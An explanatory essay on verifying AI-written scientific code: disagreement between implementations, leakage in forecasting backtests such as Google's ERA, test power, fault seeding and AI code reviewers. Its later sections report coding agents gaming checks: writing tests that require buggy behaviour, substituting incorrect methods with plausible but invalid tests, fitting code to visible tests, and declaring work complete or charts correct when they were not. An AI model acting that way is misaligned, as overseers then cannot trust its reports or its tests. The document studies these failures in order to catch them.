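Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this approach on 16 models and two sets of short programming tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared their outputs on 1,000 inputs. Where some outputs were wrong, disagreement between the programs revealed the problem in 69% of tasks in one set and 66% in the other. For GPT-4o, comparing two programs revealed the problem in 33% to 40% of cases, comparing ten in about 70%, and comparing fifty in a little over 80%.

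Ranking the models by disagreement also gave almost the same order as ranking them by actual error rate, so disagreement is useful for comparing models when there is no answer key.

But agreement between a model's outputs puts no upper limit on the error rate, because the model can make the same mistake every time. On the harder set of tasks, an average of 19% of outputs were wrong even where the researchers found no disagreement, compared with 30% across all tasks. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions or faulty reference answers.

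The earlier example shows the same weakness. Both pairs of programs have a true error rate of 5%. The independent pair disagrees 9.5% of the time, which implies an error rate of at least 4.75%, but the pair that shares mistakes disagrees only 4% of the time, which implies at least 2%.

### Disagreement without an error

The minimum error rate applies only when there is one right answer. When a specification leaves room for modelling choices, two programs can disagree without either being wrong.

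In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same data on trading in a large US investment fund from 2015 to 2024. The agents had to estimate yearly trends in six features of the market, including trading volume. Those that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so it can rise while the number of shares falls.

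This one choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' volume estimates. The middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure, the range was at most 0.25 points. For market efficiency, no single choice explained most of the disagreement.

To separate errors from choices, programmers can change one choice at a time until both programs use the same ones. If the difference in results disappears, it came from a choice, and the specification should record which option to use. If a difference remains, they can trace a single case through both programs, as the STAR team did.

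Agreement between implementations can hide a choice they all made, as well as a shared error. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares. A researcher who used only Codex might never have realised that measuring it in dollars would reverse the trend. All 150 Claude Code agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of human teams on a similar task had calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to use a trend line, but running more of them would probably not have revealed the alternative.

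Gao and Xiao therefore also listed the choices systematically. For each of ten published studies, one agent listed possible alternatives, another rejected the invalid ones, and a third ran a selection of the rest. The median cost was $56 per study. In most studies, most of the alternatives gave an effect in the published direction, but in many studies few of these effects were statistically significant.

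Different methods can lead to the same conclusion. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study of immigration and support for social policy, the AI agents used many different methods. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates in 20 runs, and Codex produced 359 in 20 runs. Most of the estimates from both agents were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most estimates from human teams.

### Making a second program more independent

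Using a different AI model helps more than changing the language or the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs that twelve models had written for 224 competition-style problems, and let groups of five programs vote. They then calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent programs the voting had achieved:

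| What the researchers varied | Same for all five programs | Not the same for all five |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Even with a mixture of models, voting achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Mixing models can also lower accuracy if some are worse than others. Groups from a single model were right more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%), presumably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial tests.

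Gorbett and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used pairs of models to judge whether statements were true. In one version of the experiment, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. A less similar model is a poor second checker if it makes many more mistakes.

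The evidence is mixed on whether better models will make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to fail the same tests as other models. Their study is more relevant here because it tested code, but it used fairly small or old models.

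Whoever writes the second program should not see the first program's code or results. In early trials without strict separation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's output. In the main experiment, the researchers deliberately showed each agent the five highest-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Many agents seem to have copied a report's method without a good reason to prefer it.

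The second programmer can instead work from the written method. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with 72 published results on immigration. AI agents given the original code reproduced all the results, but they would also have reproduced any mistakes in it. Given only the written methods, Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% of the results and Codex 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers.

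Much of the difference came from decisions the published paper did not explain. For instance, the income data used 999,996 to mean "no answer", and the paper did not say how to handle it. The agents interpreted such gaps differently, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 people. Working from the written method therefore tests the description as well as the code. The comparison also showed that one result in the paper had two stars for statistical significance when it should have had one.

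A second program can repeat a mistake in the specification, so it can help to have two people write separate specifications from the original request. Comparing them may reveal a misunderstanding, such as the confusion between beds in use and new admissions, before anyone writes code. Asking for a different method may also help, since a program that searches directly for the smallest circle containing three points doesn't need the formula that many agents misused.

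Even fully independent implementations offer little protection against a mistake that nearly everyone makes. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment, about 92% of the applicants who first saw the expected result failed to catch the 99s. Two such applicants working separately would both miss them 85% of the time, and three would all miss them 78% of the time. An automatic check for 99s would be a better use of the money than a third programmer.

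## Forecasting code and information from the future

The admissions script's one remaining fault is that its seven-day average includes three days after the forecast date. This is leakage, which means fitting or testing a model with information that would not be available when the model is used. Leakage causes harm mostly in backtests, which try a forecasting method on past dates as if the later data were unknown. In a file of old data, the later figures are only a few rows further down, so a program can easily read them by mistake.

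Most silent errors either make a backtest look worse or don't affect it. The variance fault, for instance, makes the script's ranges miss most past outcomes. But leakage makes a backtest look better, so anyone who tries several programs and keeps the best-scoring one is likely to keep one that leaks.

### A forecast with and without the future days

Suppose there were 1,000 cases on day 1 and the number rose by 40 a day, reaching 1,240 on day 7 and 1,520 on day 14. On the evening of day 7 the script forecasts admissions for the next seven days. It assumes that daily cases will stay at their latest smoothed level and that 5% of cases lead to an admission. Cases on days 8 to 14 actually averaged 1,400, so the number of admissions turned out to be

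7 × 1,400 × 0.05 = 490.

| Average used for day 7 | Days covered | Average cases | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last seven days | 1–7 | 1,120 | 392 | 98 too low |
| Centred on day 7 | 4–10 | 1,240 | 434 | 56 too low |

Using the three future days cut the error by 43%, and the reduction would be the same for any steady rise or fall. An average of the last seven days reflects the epidemic as it was three days ago, while a centred average reflects it as it is today. The middle of the forecast week is four days away, so the forecast relies on a figure that is seven days out of date without leakage and four days out of date with it.

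In real use, on the evening of day 7, days 8 to 10 have not happened yet. In pandas, `cases.rolling(7, center=True).mean()` leaves the last three days blank, so the latest usable average is the one for day 4, which covers days 1 to 7 and gives a forecast of 392. The service would have chosen the script because its backtest error was 56, but the error in use would be 98. If the script also estimates its uncertainty from past errors, its forecast range would be only about half as wide as it should be, because the error on the logarithmic scale is ln(490/434) = 0.12 in the backtest and ln(490/392) = 0.22 in use.

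### Other ways to leak

Analysts often rescale data before fitting a model by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If they calculate the average over the whole series, each early rescaled value depends on later data. Suppose a region has 100 cases a day for 50 days and then 1,100 a day for 50 days. The average is 600, so subtracting it turns each early value into −500. Without the later wave, the result would have been 0. A model fitted to the rescaled data can therefore use very negative early values to predict the wave.

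The correct code takes the average from the training period only. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that uses a small language model to look for this mistake and 65 others in scientific code. On programs that people had already labelled, the tool found every case of leakage through such preparation steps, but 35% of its warnings were false alarms.

Training and test periods can also overlap even when they share no rows. Seven-day forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday have six days in common. If a random split puts Monday's forecast in the training data and Tuesday's in the test data, the model has already been trained on most of the outcome it is tested on. Splitting by date helps, but the two periods also need a gap of about a week between them.

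The choice of which data to include can also leak information from the future. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) found a surprisingly large bias in tests of investment strategies that used the stocks belonging to an index at the end of the test period. An investor at the start could not have known which companies would do well enough to be in the index years later.

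Information from the future is harder to spot when it comes from revised data. Suppose a hospital reports 300 admissions on Saturday and corrects the figure to 400 two weeks later. The archive now shows 400, so a backtest that reads it gives the program a number nobody had on Saturday.

### The truncation test

A forecast made on day 7 can't depend on day 8, so deleting everything after day 7 must leave it unchanged. The test takes three lines:

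`full = forecast(data, day)`

`cut = forecast(data[data.date <= day], day)`

`assert abs(full - cut) < 1e-9`

The faulty script gives 434 with the full file and 392 with the shortened one, so the test fails. If the script used pandas to average whatever days are available, the shortened file would give 413, and the test would still fail. A script that averages the last seven days gives 392 both times. If the program uses random numbers, both runs need the same seed.

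*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), which has an AI model write small programs that predict share prices, pairs the truncation test with a second test. The second test changes all the prices after a given date instead of deleting them, and rejects a program if any earlier output moves by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The truncation test catches programs whose results depend on the length of the table, which stays the same when only the prices change.

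These tests can catch a bug caused by Python's negative indexing, which counts back from the end of a list. A script that compares today's cases with those a week earlier might read `cases[t - 7]`. On day 3 this becomes `cases[-4]`, the fourth value from the end, so the script reads a figure from the end of the epidemic without raising an error. According to the paper, AI-written code is particularly prone to such mistakes. The bug affects only the first week of data, so the tester has to try early dates as well as late ones.

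The cut also has to be at the right time of day. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) examined 3,897 trading programs written by AI agents, which had to make decisions when the market opened. An automatic search of the code flagged 627 that might be using the current day's data. On closer inspection, 417 used only the previous day's data, but 210 read the current day's closing price when checking whether a stock could be traded. A test that deleted only later dates would have passed all 210, because the closing price has the same date as the decision.

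A program can pass the test and still contain leaks. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, planted 33 leaks in data-processing programs, and a detector that compared two runs missed 18 of them. Fonseca's own checker labels each item of data with the time it becomes available and follows the labels through the program without running it. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected some harmless programs. Fonseca chose the leaks to be difficult, so a two-run test would probably miss fewer in ordinary code. Fonseca also proves that no checker can certify every possible program if the time at which one figure becomes available can depend on another figure's value.

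The test has to cover the whole calculation, including any scaling and fitting. If someone calculated the average from the full series last month and saved it in a settings file, shortening the data won't change that average, so the test will miss the error. The test also won't detect revised data, because the corrected figure of 400 is in a row dated before the cut.

### Leakage in published research

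Researchers were making these mistakes long before coding agents. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews of errors in studies that used machine learning. Leakage appeared in all 22 reviews, which came from 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers. The paper's definition of leakage is broader than the use of information from the future. It includes testing a model on scans from patients whose other scans were in the training data.

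By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on where people have looked, so they don't give an overall error rate. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions and other legal questions, while another found leakage through time in 11 of 58 papers on software engineering. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they would have missed many cases. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate.

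They also reran studies that predict civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Another used variables that stood in for the outcome. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the articles alone. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any of the papers.

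### Models that already know the outcome

A language model creates a kind of leakage that deleting rows of data can't remove. If its training text includes news from last winter, it may have learned how that winter's epidemic went. A model asked to write a forecasting program and test it on that winter could set the seasonal peak to the right week without reading any later data. The code would pass the truncation test because the information is in a constant that the model wrote.

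Models trained specifically to forecast have the same problem. GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for such models, changed its rules in August 2025 because so many had been trained on test data. Measuring how much a model has memorized is difficult. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that an unusually accurate forecast may come from memorized data or from a smooth series that is easy to predict.

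Language models that search the web while forecasting can also find the answer there. Researchers usually restrict the search to pages published before the date of the question, but the restriction is unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to pages from January through September 2024 that returned a page mentioning that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when a search returns only old pages, their order can reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently displayed pages about the city's Institute of Virology, probably because later events had made it famous.

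*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. With pages free of later information, the model scored 0.24, hardly better than always saying 50%. With pages that clearly gave away later events, it scored 0.108, which is what a forecaster would get by always giving about 67% to the correct answer.

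Better filters help. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an automatic filter caught 320 of 341 leaking search results, though it also threw away 577 good ones. Of the results that reached the forecaster, 1.5% still leaked. If a forecaster reads 20 results per question and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.985²⁰ = 26%.

The filter can't stop a model from using later facts it remembers from training. The paper adds that a model's written reasoning may contain no later facts even when memory has influenced the answer. The only safe test period for a language model, or for a program it writes, is one that began after the model's training data ended.

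### Google's search for better programs

Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) writes scientific software by trying thousands of programs and building on those with the best scores. It is the system behind the COVID-19 forecasts in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, and it works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, the scoring rule and an existing program, and writes a new version.
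2. ERA runs the new program and scores it.
3. ERA adds the program to a tree that records which program each one came from.
4. It picks a program from anywhere in the tree as the next starting point and repeats the process.

The choice in step 4 balances two aims. ERA wants to improve its best programs, but it also needs to explore others in case the best ones lead nowhere. It picks the program with the highest value of

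rank score + (1/n) × √N / (1 + v),

where n is the number of programs so far, v is the number of visits to this program, and N is the total number of visits to all programs. A program gets one visit when ERA creates it and another whenever ERA creates a descendant of it. With 100 programs and 400 visits, the second term is 0.1 for a program with one visit and 0.01 for a program with 19. If the rank score runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, that lifts the new program by about ten places and the much-used one by about one.

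For the COVID-19 forecasts, each run of the search tried 2,000 programs. A search this large makes the winning score misleading even without leakage. Suppose every program has a true average error of 30, and luck makes the backtest scores vary with a standard deviation of 1:

| Programs tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 27.5 |
| 2,000 | 26.6 |

The best of 2,000 appears 11% better than the rest, but on new data its average error would be 30 again. ERA's programs descend from one another and make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

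Now suppose 20 of the 2,000 programs (1%) leak, and leakage improves their scores by 2 points. One of those 20 would get the best score about three times in four. A person who writes one forecasting script perhaps has a small chance of including a leak, but a search that writes thousands and keeps the best will find leaks if any are possible.

Google guarded against luck by choosing and scoring programs on different weeks. For each period in the 2024–25 season, ERA selected a program by its performance over the previous six weeks and used it to forecast the following period. The reported scores come only from those forecasts. In a separate experiment, Google tried dozens of strategies, many of which combined ideas from two existing models. Fourteen of the strategies beat the ensemble, the official combined forecast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That comparison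 also used separate weeks, but only three, so it is much weaker evidence than a full season.

### The effect of revised data

The guard did not cover revised data. Google used the figures available on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, whereas the CDC ensemble had used the figures available each week. A former Forecast Hub modeller warned about this difference in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025). He or she noted that hospitals often correct or fill in their reports later, and that models which looked strong on past data had failed in real time. Google mentions in its paper that it ignored the difference.

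Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much it mattered. Over the whole season, Google's average error score was 11% lower than the ensemble's. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time later changed:

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's error compared with the ensemble's |
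|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | Equal |
| 1–5% | 21% | 8% lower |
| 5–10% | 20% | 5% lower |
| 10–25% | 22% | 10% lower |
| Over 25% | 18% | 31% lower |

Google had no advantage where the figures had barely changed. The nine most heavily revised of the 1,430 cases accounted for 20% of its total lead. In those nine, the ensemble's average error was 189 and Google's was 88, because the ensemble had started from badly wrong numbers and Google's programs from the corrected ones.

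Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains almost all of the improvement. The table strongly supports this, but the groups may differ in other ways. For example, places with small revisions may also be easier to forecast, which would leave less room for any model to beat the ensemble. Rerunning the search with the data as they stood each week would settle the question. An automatic system that only matched the ensemble would still be impressive, as Bracher and Funk say.

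### Forecasts made before the outcome

Google's next test avoided the problem because its system submitted forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus) during the 2025–26 season, before the outcomes were known. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that the system's combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles. According to Bracher and Funk, the system ranked first for all three diseases.

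This is much better evidence than the backtest, because nobody could use revised figures that did not exist yet, and neither the language model's training data nor search results could contain the outcome. It doesn't confirm the earlier 11%, however, because Google had substantially changed the method, replacing the single best program with a combination of several, and because a model's relative performance can vary a lot from one season to the next.

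If a group registered 2,000 forecasts in advance and later reported only the best, its score would be as misleading as the best of 2,000 backtests, because the best forecast may have been lucky. The group has to say beforehand which forecast counts, and report it whatever the result.

The main cost is time. ERA can explore in hours or days a set of ideas that would take people weeks or months, but a forecast for next week still takes a week to score. Google's backtest appeared in September 2025 and the results of the real-time test in May 2026. Small improvements take longer still to confirm. Suppose the weekly difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 8 points. For an average lead of 3 points to equal two standard errors, the comparison needs

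(2 × 8 / 3)² ≈ 28 weeks,

or about one winter season. A lead of 1 point needs 256 weeks, or about nine seasons. These figures also assume that the weeks are independent, and errors in neighbouring weeks usually aren't. For a model that projects tax revenue ten years ahead, waiting for the outcome is no help to the government that has to set the budget now.

Backtests are therefore still necessary, and they are much more reliable with a record of what the data looked like at the time. The health service can easily start one by saving a dated copy of the case file every morning, along with the forecast and the version of the script that produced it. After a year, it could backtest a new script on the figures its staff had each day, before hospitals corrected any of them.

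## Testing the tests and the reviewers

Leakage made the admissions script score better in a backtest than it would in real use, so a good score was poor evidence that it worked. Any other check can mislead in the same way. A pass is evidence that a program is right only if a faulty one would probably have failed.

### The value of a pass

Suppose a health service has 100 scripts and 25 of them contain a silent error, close to the rate Necula measured in AI-written programs. A set of tests catches 60% of the faulty scripts but also fails 4% of the correct ones, because some tests are too strict.

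| | Fail the tests | Pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scripts | 15 | 10 |
| Correct scripts | 3 | 72 |

Of the 82 scripts that pass, 10 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance that a script is faulty from 25% to 12%. A failure raises that chance to 83%, because 15 of the 18 scripts that fail are faulty.

The general rule uses odds, which here start at 25 to 75, or one third:

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × P(pass | faulty) / P(pass | correct).

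The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.40/0.96 = 0.42, which lowers the odds of an error from one third to 0.139, or 10 to 72. A pass is strong evidence that the script is correct when the ratio is near 0, and no evidence when it is 1. If the tests caught only 10% of faulty scripts, the ratio would be 0.94, and a pass would lower the chance of an error only from 25% to 24%.

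The share of faults that a check catches, which statisticians call its power, depends on the fault. Multiplying every case count by ten never exposes the variance fault in the admissions script, so passing that test is no evidence about the variance, however many datasets the tester tries. Different tests can miss the same faults, just as different AI models make the same mistakes. Passing another test with a ratio of 0.42 would therefore cut the chance of an error from 12% to about 5% only if the two tests miss different faults.

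Some checks can't catch errors because they can't fail. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Sabry (2026) re-examined an experiment on AI code review that used a benchmark of simple programming problems. The released verification code never called the benchmark's assertions, the lines that compare a program's output with the right answer, so a program could not fail for giving a wrong answer. A tester can find this kind of flaw within minutes by breaking a program on purpose and running the check.

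### Tests written from the code

An agent that has just written a program can easily write tests for it too, but the tests may record what the code does instead of what it should do. Suppose a site reports 20 cases on each of six days and nothing on the seventh, which the reporting system enters as 99. An agent that reads the faulty admissions script can work out that it will return 219/7, and might write this test:

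`assert round(average([20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 99]), 2) == 31.29`

Someone writing the test from the specification would have required an average of 20. The agent's test passes now, but it will fail once someone fixes the script.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often AI models that are shown buggy code write tests that require the buggy behaviour. They asked 11 models to write tests for 318 methods (short pieces of a program) that had contained real bugs in 17 Java projects. Each method also had a corrected version, so the researchers could run every test on both. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same contents, but the buggy version returned "false" when they were stored in different ways. A model that saw the buggy version wrote a test requiring "false".

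When the models saw the buggy code, 3.8% of their tests required the wrong behaviour and 3.0% exposed the bug. When they saw the corrected code, the figures were 0.5% and 8.5%. Most of the remaining tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the corrected code, so they were valid but didn't detect the bug.

More capable models may not solve this. Models that wrote more bug-finding tests from correct code also tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation between the percentages was still 0.72.

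Zhao and colleagues then had the models write a description of what each method was meant to do, and write the tests from that:

| What the model saw | Methods with a test that caught the bug | Methods with a test that required the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 14% | 20% |
| Buggy code and description | 16% | 19% |
| Neither | 17% | 9% |
| Description only | 23% | 15% |

The models caught slightly more bugs when they saw only the method's name, its inputs and the code around it than when they also saw the method's own code. Adding a description of the method helped much more when its code was left out. But even the best setup missed the bug in 77% of methods, partly because the models wrote the descriptions from the buggy code and sometimes copied the bug into them. An analyst who knows what the program is for could write a better description. The models date from 2025, so newer ones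 may catch more.

When the code under test is buggy, the share of it that AI-written tests run is only weakly related to whether they find the bug, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). This makes the share of code run a poor way to judge these tests, though programmers often use it.

A project in OpenAI's field report had the same trouble with an agent's tests. James Ferguson, of the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, used Claude Code to write a library that compresses data from DNA sequencers. The agent kept substituting simpler, incorrect methods and adding tests that passed and looked plausible but weren't valid. Ferguson caught the errors by reading the code after each round of changes.

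### Code that fits the tests

Tests written by someone else can also miss errors if the agent can see them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, lists several shortcuts, including writing code that works only for the sample inputs and changing the tests or their expected answers. For example, a script could pass the hand-worked admissions test by returning 592 whenever the median is 400.

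An agent can tailor its code to the tests without intending to cheat. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a genome assembly program, and gave it a small dataset for trying out changes. GPT-5.5's early proposals included setting fixed sizes for data structures to suit that dataset and reducing the number of error-correction rounds. Shringarpure improved the instructions and judged the candidate changes on a larger dataset that was not used in development.

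*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting such shortcuts, holds back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. If a program passes the visible cases and fails the hidden ones, the visible cases were a poor measure of success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions in SWE-bench Science all passed the visible tests, including the 69 that failed a hidden one, so passing the visible tests didn't help distinguish those 69 from the rest (a likelihood ratio of 1).

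Hidden tests are useful only while developers keep both the tests and their results from the agent. If a developer tells the agent which ones failed and asks for another attempt, the agent can start fitting its code to those tests too.

### HelixForge and the faulty audit

A check can also fail correct code. This happened in HelixForge, another project in OpenAI's report. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that researchers can test whether other programs find them. Its developers, at the company MinosAI, used coding agents for most of the programming.

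DNA has two strands, and sequencing machines produce short reads from both. A real mutation should usually appear in similar numbers of reads from each strand, so the team wrote an audit to check this balance. The audit looked at only a sample of the reads, and the way it drew the sample made it report a false imbalance. In response, the agents changed the mutation code, which had been correct.

Small samples alone can cause such alarms. Suppose an audit flags a mutation when at least 80% of the reads there come from one strand. If each read is equally likely to come from either strand, an audit of 30 reads per mutation will flag about one mutation in 700 by chance. If the audit samples only 10 of those reads, it will flag about one in nine. Running the audit on unedited data would show how often it raises false alarms.

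The agents' own reports were another weak check. People on most of the projects found that they couldn't rely on an agent's claim that it had finished. In a project that rewrote quality-control tools for RNA sequencing, the agent usually detected small differences between some of its numbers and the original tools' numbers, but it called them "acceptable" and declared the task complete. In a plotting library, the agent reported that charts looked correct when they had overlapping labels or a wrong axis. The developer now looks at more than 900 test charts before each release.

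In one project, an agent worked almost without supervision and built its own checks. It had to speed up a DNA-read simulator while keeping the output identical, byte for byte. The original program's output served as the correct answer, so the agent's judgement mattered much less.

### Fault seeding

The most direct way to measure a check's power is fault seeding, which means planting known errors in a program and counting how many the check finds. For the admissions script, it could work like this:

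1. Start with a version that people have checked carefully.
2. Make 20 copies and plant one realistic error in each, such as a join that loses a region or a variance where the code needs a standard deviation.
3. Run the tests on every copy, or give the copies to a reviewer who doesn't know where the errors are.
4. Do the same with some copies that contain no planted error, to count false alarms.

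If the tests catch 14 of the 20 errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%. With only 20 errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

The rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of the planted errors in a large model, and also finds 7 real errors. If real errors are as likely to be found as planted ones, the model contained about 7/0.7 = 10 real errors, and about 3 remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, it contained about 7/0.35 = 20, and about 13 remain.

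Real errors seem to be harder to find than planted ones. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between scientific papers and their code, and used GPT-5 to plant another 543. GPT-5 found 70% of the planted mismatches, while none of the 22 models in the study found more than 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 may have had an advantage in finding errors it had written. But models that found more planted mismatches also tended to find more real ones (correlation 0.94), so the planted errors ranked the models well even though they exaggerated how well GPT-5 would do in practice. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on chip designs, also found that artificial faults hid the reviewers' failure to catch real bugs.

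Reviewers are hard to score, partly because the original code may already contain errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified an error that was already there. Its automatic scoring could also credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without explaining what was wrong.

Samsonau counted such extra findings separately when testing scicode-lint, the tool that looks for leakage and other mistakes in scientific code. The tool found 85% of 148 planted errors, plus 27 real errors that were unintended. Only 58% of its warnings were right. On published research code that Samsonau had not used to develop the tool, 54% were right. Its detection rate on that code can't be calculated because nobody knows how many errors the programs contained.

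### How many errors people find

People miss many errors even when they look for them carefully. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. Panko noted in an earlier paper that people inspecting ordinary program code had found only about half of its errors.

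Those people knew their job was to find mistakes. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment, the applicants' job was to analyse data, and nearly all of them missed the 99s. Asking a colleague to "have a look" at a script is therefore a much weaker check than asking for a list of its errors.

Three independent readers who each find 63% of errors would together find

1 − 0.37³ = 95%.

In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Studies of code inspections in industry found that meetings revealed few errors beyond those participants had already noticed alone. Reviewers can save time by working separately and combining their lists.

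### The replication trial with ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people find errors in research code. The organisers divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers had already found errors in some of the papers but had not made those errors public.

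Some teams were not allowed to use AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and some were AI-led. Researchers in the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves. They had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| | Humans only | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
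| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could in principle affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as teams that had help from ChatGPT. The differences in how many minor errors the teams found could easily be due to chance.

The trial doesn't show why ChatGPT's users found fewer major errors. They may have relied on it to find errors for them, or spent time on prompts that they could have spent reading code. The number of errors found also varied a lot among human-only teams, so a few very good teams probably account for much of that group's lead.

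The teams missed 85% of the known errors on average, and the trial's estimates imply that even human-only teams missed more than three-quarters. Panko's students did much better, but their only task was to check one spreadsheet, while these teams had a day to understand a whole research project.

The trial took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the 37% reproduction rate is badly out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* found that newer agents can reproduce most published results, but that doesn't show how well they find mistakes in the code.

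### AI reviewers in 2026

Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested more recent models at finding mismatches between papers and code. For example, a paper might describe one formula while the code uses another, or the code might include an important step that the paper leaves out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini found more of the real mismatches than the other models did, but still fewer than half. Steps missing from the paper were the hardest to find, and the models did worse on long programs.

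Most of the mismatches that the models reported were genuine. For 20 papers, the researchers compiled a list of 129 mismatches, combining those already in their dataset with new ones that the models had found and the researchers had confirmed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 95% of its reports but found only 41% of the listed mismatches. GPT-5 was right in 88% and found 51%. The true detection rates are probably lower, because the list leaves out any mismatch that nobody found. A warning from such a reviewer is therefore worth investigating, but a report of no mismatches is weak evidence that the code matches the paper. The study also excluded ordinary bugs, so its results apply only to mismatches between a paper and its code.

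*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code for steps of scientific problems, and tests written by scientists showed which programs were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then reviewed the code without seeing the tests. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones.

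Those two figures give the likelihood ratio. For a program with no flag, it is 0.383/0.802 = 0.48, so if 25% of programs are faulty, a clean review lowers the chance of a fault to 14%. The table applies the same calculation to Dong's other results, again starting from 25%:

| Review | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged | Chance of a fault if not flagged | Chance of a fault if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
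| Scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 14% | 51% |
| Scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 12% | 40% |
| Scientific code, Claude Haiku 4.5, eight readings | 25.9% | 18.0% | 23% | 32% |
| General code, GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 22% | 38% |

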